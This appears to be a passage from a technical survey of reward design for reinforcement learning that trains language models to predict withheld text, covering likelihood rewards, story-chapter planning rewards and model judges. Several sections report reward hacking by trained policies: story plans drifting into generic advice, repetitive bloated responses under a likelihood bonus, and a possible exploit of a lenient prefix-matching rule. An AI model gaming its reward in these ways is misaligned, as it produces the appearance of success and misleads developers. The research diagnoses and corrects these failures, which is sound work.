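They compared the reward with several others on 50,000 university-level questions from outside mathematics. The table gives averages over six tests.

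| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 38.9 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 |
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| Rule-based answer check | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| Model verifier | 47.7 | 51.8 |
| Conditional Expectation Reward | 48.7 | 52.3 |
| Same, averaged with rules | 49.0 | 52.5 |

The new reward leads the model verifier by a point or less. VeriFree does worse than exact matching here, although the two have the same expected reward and VeriFree should be less noisy. Xiao and colleagues report no limit on answer length, so longer answers may again be the cause. When they trained on short mathematical answers instead, VeriFree beat exact matching by 5.0 points on the smaller model and 3.8 on the larger.

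Their timings also qualify the claim that likelihood rewards take little compute. Training the 4B model took 45 hours with exact matching, 57.5 with the model verifier, 58.7 with VeriFree and 67.4 with their own reward using 16 chains of thought. VeriFree saved the memory needed for a second model, but it was no faster than the verifier. With two chains instead of 16, their method took 52 hours and had an average score of 47.7, the same as the verifier's.

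### Making room for other wordings

A reward that rises with the probability of one reference text may make the policy less likely to express the same content in other words. *DARL* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in policies trained with RLPR, particularly on writing, and added a small bonus for answers that differ from the reference.

Let r(y\*) be the mean token probability of the withheld text after the chain of thought, and r(y) the same quantity for the policy's own answer. The gap between them, Δ, is r(y\*) − r(y), or zero if the policy's answer is the more probable one. The reward is

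$$R = \alpha \, r(y^*) + \beta \, \Delta \cdot \mathbb{1}\!\left[\Delta \le \frac{r(y^*)}{\gamma}\right]$$

In the main experiments, α is 0.99, β is 0.01 and γ is 10. If r(y\*) is 0.80, the policy's answer earns a bonus when its own mean probability is between 0.72 and 0.80. The rationale is that if a chain of thought makes both texts highly probable, they are likely to agree. The allowed gap grows with the probability the policy gives the withheld text, so the bonus matters less while that probability is low. The formula doesn't check whether the two texts mean the same thing, so a fluent answer with one wrong fact could also earn the bonus.

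On Qwen2.5-7B, DARL averaged 51.3 on six reasoning tests and RLPR averaged 50.0. On seven other tests, covering logic puzzles, programming and writing, DARL averaged 46.5 and RLPR 37.0. This 9.5-point gap probably overstates the effect of the bonus. When Huang and colleagues switched off the bonus in their own set-up, the average on three of those seven tests fell from 62.6 to 59.2, but the RLPR model in the main comparison averaged only 52.8 on the same three. Much of the difference must therefore come from something else, such as variation between training runs.

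The gain on writing is more consistent. It was 3.4 points in both comparisons, from 67.5 to 70.9, with a 7-billion-parameter critic model as the judge. On Llama, the RLPR policy scored 53.5 for writing and the DARL policy 71.6. The table lists the untrained Llama model at 66.3, but it repeats that score and four others from the row for an unrelated Qwen model, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. If the 66.3 is correct, RLPR made Llama's writing much worse.

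To test whether DARL made the policy more open to paraphrase, the DARL paper used another model to reword the reference answers. People checked 2,000 of the rewrites and accepted all of them. The DARL policy gave both the rewrites and the original answers a higher probability than the RLPR policy did. The test therefore shows that the DARL policy is better at predicting correct answers in any wording, but it is less clear evidence of a shift away from the original phrasing.

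### Which part of the reasoning earned the reward?

Under GRPO, all the tokens in a chain of thought share one advantage. Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, try to divide the credit more finely. They show the policy the correct answer and measure how probable it now finds each token of its earlier reasoning. They compare this with the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives the same token without seeing the answer:

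$$d_t = \log \pi(z_t \mid x^+, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

Here *x*⁺ is the prompt with the answer added. A token with a high *d* fits well with the answer and gets a somewhat higher advantage than the rest of the chain, while one with a low *d* gets a lower advantage. At the preferred setting, no token's advantage can change by more than 10%, so the log-probability reward for the whole chain still determines whether the update reinforces or discourages the chain.

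The experiments compare rewards usefully because every version used the same 21,204 training questions. The scores are averages over seven tests of mathematics and science and four of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Mathematics and science | General |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 31.5 | 34.6 |
| Log-probability reward | 31.5 | 36.4 |
| GeneralThinker | 34.0 | 37.0 |

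The log-probability reward ties with a simple check of the final answer in mathematics and science and beats it by nearly two points elsewhere. Dividing credit more finely adds 2.5 points in mathematics and science, but part of that gain comes from a test of only 40 problems, on which the score rose from 20 to 30. Without limits on each token's adjustment, training became unstable and the general average fell to 34.3, below that of the plain log-probability reward.

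Piao and Park warn that a token may look compatible with the answer because it reveals the answer, whether or not it helped the policy reach it. With withheld prose, a phrase from the hidden sentence would become much more probable once the prompt contained that sentence. A chain of thought that happened to use the phrase could then gain extra credit, even if the phrase did not help the model work out the sentence.

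## Do likelihood rewards help when the withheld text is long?

VeriFree and RLPR succeeded mostly with short answers, but a withheld paragraph may be 200 tokens long. At that length, it matters far more whether the reward is a probability or its logarithm, and a chain of thought may no longer be worth writing.

### The arithmetic of 200 tokens

Suppose that after some reasoning the policy gives every token of a 200-token passage a probability of 0.5. The probability of the whole passage is 0.5²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. If better reasoning raises each token's probability to 0.51, the passage becomes about 52 times as probable, but a reward equal to that probability grows by only 3 × 10⁻⁵⁹. If the size of the update depends on that difference, the policy learns nothing. A reward equal to the log-probability rises from −138.6 to −134.7, and this gain of about 4 is easily enough to learn from.

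GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so in exact arithmetic tiny rewards produce advantages of normal size. The table shows this for four chains of thought that differ slightly in how well they predict the passage.

| Probability of each token | Advantage, probability reward | Advantage, log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.515 | +1.72 | +1.34 |
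| 0.510 | −0.36 | +0.45 |
| 0.505 | −0.66 | −0.44 |
| 0.500 | −0.70 | −1.35 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the differences between rewards large enough to learn from, but it doesn't change their proportions. Small differences per token multiply into large ratios over 200 tokens, so the probability reward reinforces only the best chain, even though the second-best is almost as good. The signal can also be lost in software. The usual 32-bit numbers can't represent anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so these rewards would all round to zero. Many GRPO programs also add a small constant, such as 10⁻⁶, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and here that constant would be far larger than the standard deviation itself. The mean token probability, which RLPR uses, has neither problem. It ranges from 0.500 to 0.515 and gives almost the same advantages as the logarithm.

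### The same rewards on short and long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested these rewards on both short and long text. They trained two models with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers (MATH and DeepScaleR) and two sets with mostly long answers. The long sets were Alpaca, which contains general instructions with answers, and NuminaProof, which contains about 50,000 theorems with written proofs. Their reinforcement learning method subtracts the average reward of the other chains in the group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so when the probabilities used as rewards are all close to zero, the training signal is too.

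The next table covers two of the four short-answer pairings, with 32 chains of thought per problem. For greedy accuracy, the policy always picks its most probable next token. For sampled accuracy, it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Perplexity measures how badly the policy predicts the reference answer, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the answer's tokens had a typical probability of one half.

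| Training | Llama, MATH: greedy | Sampled | Perplexity | Qwen, DeepScaleR: greedy | Sampled | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 | 14.0 | 11.0 | 13.1 |
| SFT, no reasoning | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Exact match | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 | 38.3 | 38.6 | 34.9 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 15.3 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 | 39.2 | 28.8 | 2.3 |
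| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 | 37.9 | 25.8 | 1.8 |
| Log-probability per token | 43.7 | 34.8 | 2.3 | 38.1 | 25.8 | 2.0 |

All the rewards reach similar greedy accuracy. The likelihood rewards beat exact matching slightly in three of the four pairings, and in the fourth the differences are within the noise of two runs. Their perplexities differ much more. Lowering the right answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 barely changes a probability reward but sharply reduces a log-probability reward. The log-probability reward therefore trains the policy to leave some probability on every plausible answer. This gives it excellent perplexity but probably also explains the drop in sampled accuracy, since a policy that spreads its probability will sample wrong answers more often.

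Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested JEPO, which averages the probabilities of a group of chains before taking the logarithm, only with groups of four. They found no strong difference in greedy accuracy between JEPO and the plain log-probability reward, and judged that the extra complexity was not worthwhile.

Every run on the long answers used groups of four. The table shows the results for Llama. The length of the chain of thought includes formatting, which adds five tokens even when the policy writes no reasoning.

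| Training | Proofs: perplexity | Reasoning tokens | Alpaca: perplexity | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 | 3.85 | 134 |
| SFT, no reasoning | 3.04 | 5 | 2.56 | 5 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 470 | 4.84 | 59 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 | 9 | 2.59 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.56 | 14 |
| Log-probability per token | 3.06 | 9 | 2.57 | 14 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 | 2.57 | 15 |

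Llama learned nothing about proofs from the probability reward, as expected from the arithmetic, and its predictions on Alpaca got worse. The other rewards only matched SFT, and they did so by almost eliminating the reasoning, which on proofs fell from 474 tokens to about nine. Qwen's results were much the same, except that the probability reward slightly improved its Alpaca perplexity, from 4.04 to 3.66.

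The remaining reasoning no longer affected the prediction. On MATH, averaging Llama's predictions over 32 chains of thought improved its average log-probability from −0.79 to −0.68, because different chains led to different predictions. On proofs, using 32 chains instead of one left the average at −1.1124.

The log-probability reward always comes with a full-strength SFT term, which is all that remains once the chain of thought is empty. This helps explain why its results match SFT. Meta's version of the mean token probability reward also has such a term, unlike RLPR itself, which may be why it matched SFT too.

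Perplexity was also the only measure of success on long answers, and nobody checked whether any of the policies could write a valid proof. So although reasoning didn't help these models predict the wording of proofs, it may still have helped them write valid ones.

### Why the chain of thought disappeared

The untrained models predicted the correct answer better when it came straight after the question than when it followed their own reasoning. To see whether the length of the reasoning mattered, Kwiatkowski and colleagues had the untrained Llama write 1,000 chains of thought for each of 100 problems. Within a typical problem, the answer tended to have a lower log-probability after longer chains, for both MATH and proofs. Across the pooled proof chains from all problems, the correlation was close to zero and slightly positive. But training compares chains only with others for the same problem,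 so the negative correlation drives the updates and pushes the policy to write less from the start.

On MATH, reasoning trained with the log-probability reward also became shorter at first, but its length then recovered. Short answers to hard problems are difficult to guess without working them out, so longer reasoning eventually raised the reward, which it never did on proofs and general instructions.

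The group tried several ways to keep the reasoning alive:

- **A penalty for drifting from the original model.** This preserved longer chains, but the policy predicted the proofs less well.
- **A penalty for short reasoning.** Each token below a threshold of 100 to 500 cost the policy a fixed amount, which the group set to cancel what it had been gaining by writing less. The outcome was the same.
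- **A warm start.** They first trained the model to predict answers that followed its own chains of thought, without changing the chains, so that it would get used to having reasoning in front of an answer. Chains then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity stayed close to that of SFT.

The warm start removed much of the initial handicap but still produced no gain, so the handicap can't be the whole explanation. Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two others. The first is that a long chain of thought contains many choices but earns only one reward, so the model takes longer to learn which choices helped. They point out that this doesn't explain why the log-probability reward shortened reasoning on MATH while the probability reward didn't, and that if it were right, the penalty for short chains should have worked. The second is that a long answer gives the model room to reason internally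 as it writes, which a three-token answer doesn't. They suggest testing this with answers of intermediate length.

Another possible reason is that the policy predicts each token after seeing all the earlier tokens of the true proof. The first two sentences usually show whether the proof uses induction or contradiction, so a chain of thought that worked this out in advance helps predict only the first few dozen tokens. A chain that plans a different but equally valid proof makes the predictions worse, because it leads the policy to expect that proof instead.

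### A contrary result with longer training

Tang and colleagues did beat SFT on proofs with a likelihood reward, using a method called JEPO. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on proofs from the same source. At both sizes, the JEPO model predicted unseen proofs better than the SFT model after the same number of passes through the data, and its predictions were still better once both had levelled off.

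Much of the improvement came from the supervised term. When they cut its weight from 1 to 0.01 in the 70B model, progress slowed sharply, and with no supervised term the model levelled off at a worse value. They suggest that for a proof, unlike a short answer, the chain of thought is only a high-level outline, so the policy still has to learn to turn an outline into a full text.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to training. They say the JEPO runs lasted about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. The models were also larger. Either difference could matter if reasoning about proofs is slow to learn. However, JEPO uses more computation than SFT for the same number of passes through the data, because it writes several chains of thought for every proof and SFT writes none. The comparison also measured only the likelihood of the reference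 proofs. So reasoning can improve the prediction of long text, but it probably takes much more computation, and we don't yet know whether it improves the proofs the model writes.

### Planning the next chapter of a novel

With a different setup, models have kept reasoning at length even when the withheld text is much longer. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, withheld whole chapters of novels. They used 30 books published in 2024 or later, which the models were less likely to have seen, and kept four for testing. The policy, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, received a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the plot so far, notes on the three main characters, the previous chapter, and a short synopsis of the next one.

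The policy reasoned about this material and finished with a detailed plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the original model, the generator, then read the story information and the plan, and the program measured its perplexity on the real chapter. The reward depends on how much the plan improved that perplexity. With *x* as the story information, *a* as the plan and *y\** as the real chapter, the percentage improvement is

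$$I = \left[1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x, a)}{\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x)}\right] \times 100$$

VR-CLI (verifiable rewards via completion likelihood improvement) rewards a plan according to the percentage by which it lowers the generator's perplexity. An improvement below 0.05% earns 0, one from 0.05% to 1% earns 0.5, one from 1% to 2% earns 0.9, and a larger one earns 1. If perplexity is 20 without the plan and 19.7 with it, the improvement is 1.5% and the reward is 0.9.

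These percentages are small because perplexity is an average over tokens. A 2% improvement on a 2,000-token chapter raises the chapter's total log-probability by about 40. Before training, the policy's plans made the generator's predictions 0.06% worse on average.

People who work in creative writing then compared chapters that the frozen generator had written from different plans, along with chapters from a version of the generator trained with SFT. The table shows the estimated probability that a reader prefers the first method to the second.

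| Comparison | Overall | Plot | Creativity | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained plan vs no plan | 76.5% | 52.9% | 81.2% | 46.7% |
| Trained plan vs untrained plan | 64.7% | 62.5% | 70.6% | 61.5% |
| Trained plan vs SFT | 90.0% | 89.5% | 84.2% | 89.5% |
| Untrained plan vs no plan | 66.7% | 72.2% | 57.1% | 68.8% |

The second row is the best test of the reward, since both methods write a plan and only one was trained. The trained policy did better on every measure, but each comparison used only 20 pairs of chapters, and a split of 13 to 7 or wider would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The SFT result is weak evidence about SFT in general, because that model had only about 1,000 chapters to learn from and fell into repetition. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the benefits were smaller, and readers preferred the untrained model's plans for creativity and language.

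Two results give the reward some independent support. Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity correlated modestly with readers' choices (0.33). Chapters from the trained and untrained policies also had the same ROUGE-L F1 against the real chapters (0.11), so readers weren't simply preferring chapters whose wording was closer to the author's.

### When the plans turned into general advice

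*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, reports that under VR-CLI the policy's reasoning became repetitive and drifted towards generic writing advice, such as that the chapter should be interesting. Such advice can earn a reward because it makes the generator assign a higher probability to polished literary prose, and therefore to almost any published chapter.

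Their remedy was to subtract the improvement that the same plan produces on a random chapter *c* from another book:

$$R = I(y^*) - \gamma \, I(c)$$

Suppose γ is 1. A plan full of general advice might improve the real chapter by 2.0% and the unrelated one by 1.6%, for a reward of 0.4. A specific plan that improves the real chapter by 1.5% and the unrelated one by 0.1% would earn 1.4. The general advice would have scored higher under the original reward.

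With the new reward, the ratio of distinct words to total words rose from 0.046 to 0.136 in the plans, but only from 0.072 to 0.087 in the reasoning before the plan. The policy still wrote an average of 721 tokens after training, compared with 832 before. When Gurung and colleagues let it replace parts of its reasoning with internal vectors, it wrote only 193 tokens but still kept about 69% of the gain in the reward.

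### Subtracting the score for no reasoning

VR-CLI compares the generator's prediction with a plan to its prediction without one. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), a method from NVIDIA, makes a similar comparison on ordinary documents. The policy writes a thought before predicting the next token of a document. The reward is the log-probability of the true token after the thought, minus its log-probability under a slowly updated copy of the model that hasn't seen any thought, so it is positive when the thought helps.

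It seems natural that such a reward would teach the policy to think only when thinking helps, but the subtraction has no effect on the update. Let sᵢ be the log-probability after thought *i*, and *b* the log-probability without a thought. All *G* thoughts in the group concern the same token, so *b* is the same for all of them, and the method's advantage becomes

$$A_i = \frac{G}{G-1}\big[(s_i - b) - (\bar{s} - b)\big] = \frac{G}{G-1}(s_i - \bar{s})$$

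The baseline cancels out of the advantages, whatever its value. In the paper's example, four thoughts receive rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, so all of them make the prediction worse than no thought would. Their advantages are −0.33, −0.07, +0.07 and +0.33, so the update reinforces the last two. Adding 1 to every reward would make every thought appear to help, but the advantages would be the same.

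Hatamizadeh and colleagues correctly argue that reinforcing the least harmful thought still raises the expected reward, because it moves probability from worse thoughts to better ones. But they also say that the slow-moving baseline guards against reward hacking, which it can't do if it doesn't affect the update. The baseline is mainly useful for showing whether the thoughts help.

Comparing the likelihood with and without reasoning changes the update when something keeps the no-reasoning baseline from cancelling within the group. VR-CLI's thresholds do this by giving zero reward to every plan that fails to improve the prediction by at least 0.05%. RLPR does it by setting negative differences to zero. In the contrastive reward for chapters, the subtracted amount doesn't cancel because it depends on the plan and so varies within the group.

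RLP still produced sizeable gains. On a set of mathematics and science tests, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 30.3 before training, 30.9 after ordinary training on the same amount of text, and 36.0 after RLP. After the same further training, the three versions averaged 39.3, 39.9 and 42.5, so RLP's advantage shrank but remained. Writing thoughts takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also gave ordinary training 35 times as much text to equalize the computation used. On a slightly different average, that version scored 38.0 and RLP scored 43.4.

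However, RLP doesn't test whether a single chain of thought can help with a long passage. Each reward concerns one token, so the method never multiplies probabilities across tokens and avoids the problem of them vanishing. These experiments used one random token per document, and scoring 200 tokens this way would take 200 separate groups of thoughts.

### Why the reasoning survived in the story experiments

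The proof and story experiments differ in several ways that could explain why reasoning collapsed in one and not the other.

In the proof experiments, the policy both reasons and predicts the withheld text, and the supervised term directly improves its predictions. The policy can therefore raise its reward without reasoning, by learning how proofs usually read. In the story experiments, the generator stays fixed, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing a more useful plan.

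In the proof experiments, a long chain of thought also separates the question from the text that the model must predict, and the untrained models predicted that text worse with the reasoning in between. The story generator, by contrast, receives only the final plan of about 100 tokens, not the policy's earlier reasoning, which can run to 700 tokens.

The thresholds may matter too. The early plans did slightly more harm than good, so under a plain log-probability reward an empty plan would have scored higher than the average one, and the policy might have learned to write nothing. With thresholds, an empty plan and a harmful one both earn zero, so the reward no longer favors writing nothing over writing a harmful plan.

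The frozen generator seems the most important of these, because it removes the easiest way to raise the reward without reasoning. The tasks also differ. A chapter plan can determine who appears and what they do, which affects the text for pages, while much of a proof follows from its first lines. Training on proofs with a frozen generator would help separate these explanations.

### How much of the reward is for wording?

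The log-probability reward sums over tokens with equal weight. In the drug-trial example, doubling the probability of "lowered" adds 0.69 to the reward, and so does making 35 other tokens 2% more probable. A long passage has many more than 35 ordinary tokens. A chain of thought can make all of them slightly more probable by matching the author's tone, level of formality or favorite phrases, so the passage's style may affect the reward more than its few decisive facts do.

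Comparing chains within a group partly solves this problem, since tokens that are equally probable after every chain cancel out. A developer could also give extra weight to the tokens whose probability varies most between chains. That would reduce the influence of many small shifts in style, but a chain could still score higher just because it happens to use the original's words.

A plan can raise a chapter's likelihood even if it contains nothing specific to that chapter. The clearest evidence that this happens in practice is the drift towards generic advice in the story experiments.

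Likelihood can also stay flat while a model's answers become more accurate. Tang and colleagues trained 70B models on mathematical questions whose answers were often long expressions, at least 40% of which couldn't be verified by an automatic checker. Reinforcement learning with that checker made the model more accurate on new questions but didn't raise the probability of the reference answers. A correct expression has many equivalent forms, so the model could get better at producing one of them without becoming more likely to produce the one in the dataset. JEPO raised both accuracy and likelihood. On the questions that the checker couldn't handle, a judge model rated JEPO's answers slightly more accurate than those of the model trained with the checker, so likelihood rewards can help where no exact check works.

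### Rewarding the likelihood of the model's own text

All these rewards measure the probability of a fixed text that someone else wrote. By contrast, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* by Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) shows that rewarding a model for the probability of its own output can go badly wrong.

They studied requests with constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers in the answer. Models trained only on these checks satisfied the constraints but neglected the request. To correct this, they added a small bonus for responses to which a frozen copy of the original model assigned high probability, given the request without its constraints. They expected probable responses to be sensible. The table shows the results for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10.

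| Training | Constraints met | Quality | Average log-probability | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint checks | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks and likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Checks and bonus within a range | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the bonus, responses became more probable, more than three times as long, and highly repetitive. The share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.71 to 0.18. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model gives the next repetition a very high probability, so repeating it raises the average. The constraint checks lowered quality even without the bonus, so the bonus doesn't explain the whole decline. But the checks alone made responses shorter, so the bonus likely caused the extra length and repetition.

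The last row shows the group's solution, which gives a fixed bonus only when the log-probability falls within a range. Two responses from the original model, one written with the constraints and one without, set the limits. A response above the upper limit gets no bonus, even if it meets every constraint.

A policy that reconstructs withheld text can't inflate its reward by repeating a phrase in its attempt, because the reward scores the withheld text, which stays the same. The policy can still influence the probability of that text through its chain of thought or plan, which is how generic writing advice earned a reward.

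## How does a model judge decide that two texts mean the same?

To use a semantic judge, the developer prompts a second language model with a description of what counts as a match, which the other scores leave to a formula or an encoder's training. The prompt's wording determines whether a reconstruction that is incomplete or includes an invented detail gets any credit.

### What the judge reads and what it returns

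Tencent's method, RLPT (reinforcement learning on pre-training data), has one of the simplest prompts. Li and colleagues show the judge the attempt and several sentences of the original, starting at the gap. The judge must decide whether the attempt means the same as the opening of that passage and reply with a score of 0 or 1, without explanation. The judge never sees the text before the gap, so if the original uses "it" where the attempt uses "the drug", the judge has to guess whether both refer to the same thing.

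The judge in *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) grades answers to questions about a passage. It receives the question, a reference answer and the model's answer. The model's answer must convey everything in the reference and contradict none of it, but it may add other details. A program scores the answer zero unless the last "yes" or "no" in the judge's reply is "yes". Because added details are allowed, an attempt at the drug-trial sentence could add that two patients fainted and still pass. Under RLPT's prompt, the judge should reject that attempt unless the original text goes on to mention the fainting.

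A judge can also return a grade. For example, *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a 1-to-10 similarity score for predicted research insights. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) recommends at least three grades, because a pass or fail doesn't show how far an attempt was from the cutoff.

Another approach is to ask questions about the content, as Zhao and colleagues did for their gist and detail rewards. One model, the *interpreter*, answers using only the reconstruction. The judge, which doesn't see the reconstruction, grades the answer against the original from 0 to 4, and a program divides the grade by 4 to give a score between 0 and 1. Vague answers should earn 0, as should wrong values of the right kind, such as a different date.

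### The drug trial under two judges

Suppose the policy makes a fourth attempt, D: "The drug lowered blood pressure because it slowed the heart." D gets the effect right and the mechanism wrong. The table shows what a yes/no judge and a question-answering judge should return if they make no mistakes. The two questions for the question-answering judge are what happened to blood pressure and how the drug caused the change.

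| Attempt | Yes/no reward | Advantage | Effect | Mechanism | Average reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, true paraphrase | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.51 |
| B, reversed claim | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| C, vague | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| D, half right | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.30 |

Both judges rank A first and give B zero, which neither ROUGE-L nor BLEU did. The yes/no judge's score discourages D as much as the reversed claim, while the question-answering judge's score mildly reinforces it. If A were missing from the group, the yes/no judge would give every attempt zero and the policy would learn nothing, but the question-answering judge would still favor D.

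The questions also limit what the judge can notice. An attempt that answers both correctly but invents a side effect would get full marks, because neither asks about side effects. Guessing can also inflate the score, because Zhao and colleagues instruct the interpreter to always give its best guess. Given only C, which says that the drug had an effect, the interpreter might guess that blood pressure fell, since many drugs lower it. The judge would mark that answer correct and credit C with something the policy never wrote.

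In one of their tests, the interpreter could get much of its score by guessing. It gave the right sex for 70% of patients with no text at all, the same as when it read the trained inverter's reconstructions. For age, the figures were 20% without any text and 27% with the reconstructions. It would be better to leave out questions that the interpreter can answer without the reconstruction. Subtracting its no-text score wouldn't help, because that score would cancel out when the advantages are computed, as RLP's baseline does.

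### How many grades should a judge use?

A yes/no judge gives the policy no training signal when all the attempts in a group get the same verdict. If 5% of attempts at a passage deserve a yes, a group of eight will contain no such attempts about 66% of the time. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) graded answers against a list of criteria and reports an extreme case. Under pass/fail scoring, only 21 of 6,000 answers received any reward. With six answers per group, at most 21 of the 1,000 groups could have produced an update. Some of the failed answers had met around 90% of the weighted criteria.

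*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 as GRPO rewards for open-ended medical and research questions. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight training settings. They also produced a better policy in seven of the eight comparisons with the more capable judge, but in only three of the other eight. Finer ratings therefore seem to help mainly when the judge can use them reliably.

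When a judge gives fine grades, GRPO can make a trivial difference look large. If seven attempts get a 6 and one gets a 7, the 7 receives an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. A yes/no judge would produce the same advantages if one attempt were correct and seven failed. But the one-point gap might disappear if the judge graded the attempts again. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) makes a similar point about fractional rewards averaged over many people's answers, where an answer chosen by one person can receive as much weight as one chosen by everyone. Its runs with a control on output length still trained well, so this is a worst case.

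In *CoRPO* (2025), replacing a scale of 0 to 10 with four grades raised the average score on tasks like those in training from 0.37 to 0.56. Neither this experiment nor the true/false comparison involved withheld prose, but together they suggest that a short scale with clearly described grades works better than either a true/false verdict or a long scale.

### RLPT: predicting the next sentence of ordinary text

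RLPT is the fullest test of a yes/no judge on withheld text. Li and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses (a "cold start"), because a raw language model may not follow the request to reason and then mark its prediction. They filtered the web text to remove near-duplicates, anything that overlapped with the test sets, low-quality documents and very short sentences. They also added selected mathematical questions and answers, so the training data was not all ordinary prose.

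In one example from the paper, the text splits the integral in a Fourier transform into a cosine part and a sine part, and shows that the sine part is zero. The policy reviews these steps, considers whether the author might treat a special case separately, and predicts a sentence that combines the results into the final formula. Here the earlier text nearly determines what comes next, so a judge has a much clearer basis for its verdict than it would for a sentence in a travel blog.

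Li and colleagues first tried a strict rule that compared each attempt with exactly one hidden sentence, but it rejected many good predictions. Suppose the sentence after the drug-trial one is "The effect lasted six hours." A policy that correctly predicts both sentences would fail, because its attempt says more than the hidden sentence does. These are false rejections, though the paper calls them false positives. They were common because sentences vary so much in how much they contain, and the policy couldn't know where the author had ended the sentence. Using a language model to divide the text into reasoning steps brought no clear improvement.

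The looser *prefix rule* accepts an attempt that matches the opening of the true continuation, wherever the attempt stops. Under this rule, the policy wrote longer responses and did better on mathematical tests. However, the policy might exploit the rule by writing shorter attempts, which have fewer chances to be wrong. For example, "The drug lowered blood pressure" is a fair match for the opening of the passage without explaining why the drug worked. Attempts could have become shorter even as responses grew, because a response also includes the chain of thought. Requiring a minimum amount of content, or adding reward for each further sentence matched, would discourage short attempts.

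The table compares three models after the cold start and after RLPT.

| Test | Llama 3.2 3B: cold start | RLPT | Qwen3-4B: cold start | RLPT | Qwen3-8B: cold start | RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.4 | 59.4 | 77.8 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 83.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 34.7 | 36.2 | 59.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 68.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 16.7 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 39.4 | 45.5 | 47.5 |
| SuperGPQA | 15.8 | 19.2 | 32.3 | 34.3 | 37.8 | 40.1 |
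| KOR-Bench | 39.1 | 39.4 | 50.7 | 56.7 | 55.1 | 55.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 14.4 | 15.9 | 51.7 | 52.7 | 57.6 | 59.7 |

No score fell, and the gains cover general knowledge, science and logic puzzles. The largest gains are less certain than they look, partly because GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions. Qwen3-4B's gain of 8.1 points is 16 more correct answers. Before RLPT, Llama scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on that test, so some of its improvement probably came from giving answers in a usable form.

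Li and colleagues then tested whether RLPT still helped when followed by ordinary reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-4B solved, averaged over 64 attempts per problem.

| Training after the cold start | MATH-500 | AMC23 | Minerva | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 65.9 | 38.2 | 20.6 | 21.9 |
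| RLPT | 87.4 | 77.1 | 40.1 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Checkable answers | 89.1 | 76.3 | 41.6 | 27.6 | 27.7 |
| RLPT, then checkable answers | 90.6 | 79.7 | 42.1 | 29.9 | 29.0 |

On the two AIME competitions, RLPT alone scored within half a point of training on checkable answers, but their gains partly overlap. RLPT alone added 6.6 points on AIME24 and 5.3 on AIME25. When training on checkable answers followed, RLPT added only 2.3 and 1.3 points.

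These experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the judge. Li and colleagues don't report any runs that used the same text with an overlap score, an embedding score or a likelihood reward, or any that gave the cold-start model more SFT on that text. Their comparison of the strict and prefix rules shows that the definition of a match matters, but both rules used a model judge. They also don't name the judge model, so it's unclear how capable the judge needs to be.

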